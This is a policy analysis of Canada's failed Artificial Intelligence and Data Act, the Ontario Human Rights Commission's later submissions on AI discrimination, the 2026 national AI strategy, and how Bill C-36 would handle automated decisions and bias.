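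According to the same submission, the department had defended the arrangement by saying that AI changes quickly, so those who write the policy and those who administer it need to work closely together. In November 2023 it made a partial concession, proposing to let the commissioner conduct audits directly, enter business premises, test systems and publish an annual report. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and give written reasons.

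The commissioner would still have been an official in the industry department, and the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers if the post was vacant. Only the minister could have ordered a company to fix or withdraw a system. Before the amendments, the minister could have stopped a system only if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The amendments added cases where there was no way to bring the company into compliance. This matters for discrimination because it might cover a hiring tool whose bias nobody managed to reduce.

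The commissioner gained investigative powers but not independence, and people affected by a system still had no right to complain. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who supported the bill, also thought the commissioner could not do the job alone. She recommended an agency like the Competition Bureau, with its own specialists and resources.

### A human rights impact assessment

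LEAF asked for an "equity and privacy audit" before anyone used or sold an AI system, with the results made public. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) later called for human rights impact assessments of all AI systems, both at the start and during use, in as much depth as the risk required. ICLMG (2026) was still recommending LEAF's audit more than a year after the bill died.

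The amendments came closest to the critics' position on assessing and testing high-impact systems. Before first selling such a system, a company would have had to assess the adverse impacts of its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, take measures against harm and biased output, and test whether those measures worked. The organisation operating the system would then have had to run its own tests and provide human oversight. This was a real improvement on the original bill, which required measures to identify and reduce risk but did not require a system to be tested before release.

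The assessment was still not the kind of human rights assessment that LEAF wanted, or that the OHRC later sought in Bill 194. The text did not name any rights that the assessment had to cover, and it left the assessment's content to regulations. The public would have seen a description of the measures taken but not the assessment itself. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, would have needed a third party to check compliance before release, but a system built only for hiring would not.

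The amendments would also have changed which harms an operator had to report. The original bill required notice of "material harm". Under the amendments, an operator would have had to stop the system and report to the commissioner if it caused "serious harm", for which the guide's examples were death and bodily harm. This threshold was probably higher, so discrimination in hiring would have been even less likely to trigger a report.

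Adrian Schauer, whose company AlayaCare sells home care software, gave a considered reply from business. In the openparliament.ca transcript, he gave the hypothetical example of a model that allocates care and concludes, without being programmed to, that left-handed people can manage with less of it. He argued that developers should use representative training data and be open about how their systems work. But he said the decision about who deserves care belongs to the health authority, and the law should not hold developers responsible for it. He praised the government's plan to give separate duties to those who build models, those who turn them into products and those who operate them.

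That division is sensible, and the amendments adopted it. But his example also supports testing by the developer, because the health authority might never think to check whether left-handed patients were getting less care.

### Split the bill or pass it

Many critics did not believe that amendments could fix AIDA. In September 2023, 45 organisations and experts wrote to the minister asking him to take it out of Bill C-27. LEAF (2023), a signatory, said that separating AIDA would allow time for proper study and consultation, and listed at least five changes the government should make if it kept AIDA in the bill. The government had introduced AIDA without consulting the public, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) had already asked it to hold formal consultations with the communities most affected. In March 2024, Balsillie and colleagues repeated the call to split the bill,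 emphasising the Assembly of First Nations' complaint that Canada had not consulted First Nations as nations. Another call to separate AIDA followed in April.

The minister argued that delay would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada for many more years, by which time the harm would be difficult to undo. Quaid and her colleague Céline Castets-Renard also wanted the bill passed, with clearer drafting, because "delay is just not an option". McSorley replied at the November hearing that the government expected to need until 2025 to write AIDA's regulations anyway, so it could use those years to consult. This was a good reason to consult, but redrafting the Act would still have delayed regulation, since the regulations would have had to wait for the new Act.

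The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also complained about the process, saying the committee had planned only five hearings on AIDA after the minister's amendments. In early December, about a week after the text arrived, Conservative member Bernard Généreux said the committee had not yet had a chance to read it.

INDU began clause-by-clause study in April 2024, voting on each clause and any amendments to it. It started with the privacy legislation at the front of the bill, while AIDA was in clause 39, near the end. The committee was still on the privacy provisions when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session and every government bill that has not passed, so Bill C-27 died before the committee had voted on any of the minister's amendments to AIDA.

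## The Commission's position since the bill died, 2025–2026

On 29 October 2025, almost ten months after AIDA died, the Ontario Human Rights Commission responded to a federal consultation on a new national AI strategy with three recommendations. The response is the clearest known account of what the Commission wants from the federal government. It did not mention AIDA or ask for a replacement bill.

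The Commission wanted the strategy to explicitly recognise Canada's human rights laws (the Charter, the Canadian Human Rights Act and the provincial and territorial statutes). These laws already apply to AI, as the Commission pointed out, so recognition would not add a duty. The Commission hoped it would help the people who build and run AI systems know that the laws apply. It also asked the government to include in the strategy the same six principles it had wanted in Bill 194, and to encourage public and private organisations to use human rights impact assessments.

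The Commission based part of its case on Canada's international commitments. Canada is one of 47 countries committed to the OECD's AI Principles, which say that those who develop and operate AI should respect non-discrimination and equality throughout a system's life. It has also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which requires parties to take measures to ensure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination, and to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights.

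The Commission says Canada committed itself to the convention's equality article by signing. This slightly overstates the effect of signing, since a treaty of this kind normally binds a state only after ratification, and Canadian courts do not enforce a treaty until legislation puts it into effect. The OECD principles are not legally binding. The equality article also relies on international and domestic law to define discrimination, so it would probably give a rejected applicant in Ontario little protection beyond the Code's. The convention is more useful to the Commission on assessment and prevention, which human rights statutes barely regulate.

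### The newer evidence

The Commission again cited the Dutch benefits affair, along with more recent cases, some of them Canadian. In Toronto, landlords used a program called YieldStar to set rents. Citing research by Martine August and Cloé St-Hilaire (2025), the Commission reported increases of as much as 40 per cent in the neighbourhoods with the lowest rents, where low-income, racialised and newcomer residents were overrepresented. It wrote that landlords had "misused" the technology, although the federal Competition Bureau had only opened an investigation into possible collusion.

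The rent case would have been hard to fit into AIDA's definition of bias. A program that raises everyone's rent in a poor district does not treat a Black tenant worse than the white tenant next door. The harm shows only when someone compares districts. Several groups had asked INDU to cover this kind of collective harm.

The Commission also returned to Facebook, whose advertising tools it had challenged in 2019. It cited a February 2025 decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the company's platform still discriminated. The Commission described the finding as covering gender and age, but the decision's title mentions only gender. The Dutch case is about how the company displays job advertisements to users, whereas the 2019 complaint was about advertisers choosing to exclude people. Taking that choice away from advertisers will not fix the discrimination if the ad system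 can produce the same result without it.

Some of the American evidence is stronger because it comes from a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission found that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without proper procedures. The system wrongly flagged thousands of customers as security risks, and staff followed them, made them leave or called the police. The likelihood of a false alarm varied by race and sex.

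The Commission also said, citing an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, that mortgage algorithms were 80 per cent more likely to reject Black applicants than white ones. At that rate, a lender that rejected 10 of every 100 white applicants would reject 18 of every 100 Black applicants. The Commission did not say whether the applicants had similar finances, so the figure alone does not show how much of the gap is due to discrimination.

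Spain's software for rating the danger to women who report domestic violence often underestimated it. The Commission linked these low ratings to inadequate police action in hundreds of cases where a partner later killed the woman. This is mainly evidence about accuracy, and it explains why the Commission listed "valid and reliable" first among its principles. The number of deaths doesn't show whether police would have judged the danger better without the software.

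The evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, comes from three academic studies:

- Sorokovikova, Chizhov, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, compared several models. By the Commission's account, applications such as ChatGPT and Claude consistently encouraged people to negotiate for much lower salaries depending on the sex, ethnicity or refugee status they gave.
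- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Large Language Model Retrieval*, studied the screening of job applications. The Commission took from their work that such tools still disadvantage people by race and other characteristics, and more so when someone has several of them.
- Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), varied the kind of English a person used. The models recommended less desirable jobs and harsher criminal sentences for speakers of some dialects.

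The dialect study matters most for the law because the way a person writes can be a proxy for race, so an employer could not remove the problem by deleting names and photographs from applications. The Wilson and Caliskan study supports AIDA's inclusion of grounds "in combination", because testing each ground separately could miss the worst effects.

The Commission gave no figures for any of the three studies, so its submission shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The studies also tested models rather than examining what employers or judges decided, and AI companies replace their models every few months. This is more a reason for employers to test the model they use, and to test again when the vendor updates it, than a reason to dismiss the findings. The Commission had asked for such testing in its Bill 149 submission.

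One citation does not fit its claim. The Commission wrote that AI for cancer screening and other diagnostics is less reliable for racialised and other groups, but the paper it cited is about cardiovascular disease.

### Mandatory in Ontario, encouraged in Ottawa

In 2024 the Commission wanted Bill 194 to make impact assessments mandatory for public bodies. A year later it asked the federal government only to encourage such assessments. A strategy cannot impose a duty as a statute can, but that does not fully explain the weaker request. A government can announce a statute in a strategy, and in 2021 the Commission had asked Ontario to turn a policy framework into law.

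There are other possible reasons. One is that Bill 194 applied only to public bodies, while the federal recommendation extended to private companies, although the Commission had asked for compulsory testing by private employers a few months earlier. Another is that the Commission has less standing in Ottawa than in Toronto. It may also have picked a request that the government was likely to accept. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, had stressed both safety and keeping Canada attractive to industry, and the Commission wrote that it "firmly shares these views". Neither this submission nor the Commission's later account of it to the United Nations shows which explanation is correct.

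The milder request is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The Commission argued that "merely acknowledging the importance of human rights" would not move developers and operators. Groups that audit AI systems had told it that discrimination often goes unexamined for lack of expertise. It even described impact assessments as a requirement of the Council of Europe convention. Companies that do not know how to look for bias, or do not care to, are the least likely to respond to encouragement.

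### The principles of January 2026

On 21 January 2026 the Commission and the IPC jointly released the six principles. The Commission had already presented them, with definitions, to the federal government the previous October, describing them as the content of the two bodies' 2023 statement. It described their history more accurately in its submission to the UN Human Rights Committee, writing that the 2023 position had "informed the later development" of the principles.

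Under the October definitions, a valid and reliable system produces accurate results for the purpose it is used for, so a tool that works well for one task may fail the principle when an organisation uses it for another. "Human rights affirming" means that institutions must prevent discrimination, remedy it effectively and ensure that everyone can benefit from the system. Accountability includes keeping a human involved in the process.

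Most of the definitions are addressed to institutions that develop, provide or use AI, and they grew out of a statement about Ontario's public sector. The principle on privacy also refers to developers and providers. The principles are not binding by themselves, because neither body can make law and the province had left all six out of its AI statute. A hospital that bought a discriminatory system would breach the Code whether or not it had heard of the principles. They are useful in practice because they show a hospital in advance what two public watchdogs expect of it.

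### What the Commission told the United Nations

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, was due to review Canada in March 2026. It had drawn up its list of issues in August 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The Ontario Human Rights Commission therefore raised AI, under non-discrimination and privacy, as an issue the committee might not have foreseen.

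Much of what the Commission reported concerned the police. In November 2021, it had warned the Toronto Police Services Board that AI can perpetuate historic discrimination through developers' biases or biased data. In a later letter, it complained that the board's AI policy was unclear about how to assess the risk of systems in use and what would happen if a tool turned out to pose a high risk to human rights. The Commission's inquiry into the Toronto police had found racial disparities in charges and recommended deleting photographs, fingerprints and other biometric data from charges that did not lead to a conviction. Deleting the photographs would also limit whom a facial recognition search could find.

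In a separate passage on gender-based violence, the Commission raised sexual deepfakes, which it described as a new form of harassment. This extended its work on AI, which had mostly dealt with systems that score or select people, to the harm caused by what people make with AI.

In two of its closing points to the UN committee, the Commission asked for a clear division of the Covenant's obligations between federal, provincial and municipal governments, and for a review of how well governments have funded provincial human rights institutions. It did not ask the committee to recommend an AI law, and none of its closing points mentions AI. But both requests matter more without specific duties on AI companies, because people harmed by an AI system have to work out which law applies and then rely on those institutions.

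### "AI for All"

The federal government published its strategy on 4 June 2026, after receiving more than 11,000 submissions. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the strategy would bring new legislation, investments and programs over five years. The Commission had welcomed the vision statement in the 2025 consultation because it included a future in which AI "protects human rights". The opening vision in the final text, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, refers instead to trust, opportunity, sovereignty and shared values.

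In the chapter on protecting Canadians, the government acknowledged that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, health care and public services, and that biases in algorithms can harm vulnerable communities. It committed to updating laws and standards to protect vulnerable groups from "algorithmic biases". But the actions listed under that commitment are a consumer privacy law, online safety laws, protection for elections and a continuing review of the federal Privacy Act. The chapter does not mention the Charter, any human rights statute or human rights impact assessments.

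Some of the other measures could help. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models, and a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. It also committed the government to Gender-Based Analysis Plus, a federal method for assessing how policies affect different groups, and promised to promote a 2025 national standard on accessible and equitable AI. Certification could be valuable if products had to pass a test for discrimination, but the government has not said that it would require one.

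The strategy also includes the kind of system the Commission worries about. The government is spending $50 million over five years to modernise its Job Bank, an employment service, partly with AI that automatically matches people to jobs. Nothing indicates that this system is biased. But the Commission had just cited research in which language models steered speakers of some dialects towards worse jobs, and a matching service could repeat such an error nationwide. The Job Bank would be a good place for the government to carry out the assessment that the Commission wants it to encourage.

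Lawyers did not expect a new AIDA. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, concluded that the government was not considering comprehensive AI legislation for now. Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* described the existing protection as a patchwork of privacy and human rights rules. The Commission had asked Ottawa to recognise the human rights part of that patchwork, so on this point it had asked for little more than Canada already had.

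### The bills of 2026

Within two weeks of the strategy, the government introduced two narrower bills. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would place safety duties on social media platforms, chatbots and other online services, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June, would replace the federal privacy law for business. In August, Parliament's official record, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed no activity on Bill C-36 beyond first reading. In mid-September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that Parliament would decide the bill's fate in the fall session.

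Bill C-36 revives the privacy part of Bill C-27 without AIDA, which contained C-27's duty to reduce bias. The law firm WeirFoulds noted that the new bill contains no equivalent AI legislation. According to Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026), the preamble of C-27 recognised that AI should uphold Canadian values in line with international human rights law. Bill C-36 has no preamble and drops this language, but it calls privacy a fundamental right, which C-27 did not.

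The new bill would regulate automated decisions. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems that assist or replace human judgement, where the result could have a legal or similarly significant effect. A company would have to publish a general account of such systems and, on request, explain a particular result in plain language, including the type and source of the personal information and the main factors behind the result. The person could then make written representations to an employee able to review the result, but would have no express right to object to automated decisions.

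This comes close to the individual explanations that the Commission sought in Ontario, but the bill would not give them to most of Ontario's job applicants. It covers personal information handled in commercial activities, but it covers employees and job applicants only at federally regulated businesses. Someone whose résumé was rejected by a bank's software could therefore ask why, but an applicant rejected by an Ontario retailer could not. An Ontario tenant turned down by a scoring program probably could, since renting out an apartment is a commercial activity. AIDA with the minister's amendments would have done nearly the opposite, because its list of high-impact uses included hiring but not housing.

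An explanation would not show the tenant how the program treats other people, so it could not replace a test for bias. According to Osler, the bill prohibits re-identifying people in data that looks anonymised, but would let a company do so to test whether a model is fair. The bill would not require such a test.

The rules on consent come closest to AIDA's preventive duty. A company claiming a legitimate interest in using personal information without consent would first have to identify any reasonably foreseeable adverse effects on the individual and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Discrimination could be one of those effects. However, a company that obtained consent could skip this assessment, and someone applying for a flat can rarely refuse consent.

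The bill also requires a company's purposes to be ones that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The factors for judging this include how sensitive the information is and whether less intrusive means exist, but Gowling WLG's text of the clause does not mention discrimination. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could still reasonably decide that a discriminatory purpose is inappropriate, but companies would not know whether the regulator accepted that reading until a case arose.

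Enforcement would be better than under AIDA in one respect, because people could complain. A new federal commission could order a company to comply, and after a final finding against the company, people could sue for losses caused by the breach. But these remedies would cover only breaches of the privacy law. A landlord who explained an unfair score accurately and on time would have met the duty to explain it.

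The government's legal review of the bill did not discuss equality either. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on how the bill may affect Charter rights, covers searches, freedom of expression and the rights of people charged with offences. The omission is not a defect in the bill, because the statement is not meant to be exhaustive and the Charter's equality guarantee restrains governments rather than landlords or banks. The omission also fits a law about personal information. Under the bill, a company's duty to prevent discrimination would still come from the Code or the Canadian Human Rights Act.
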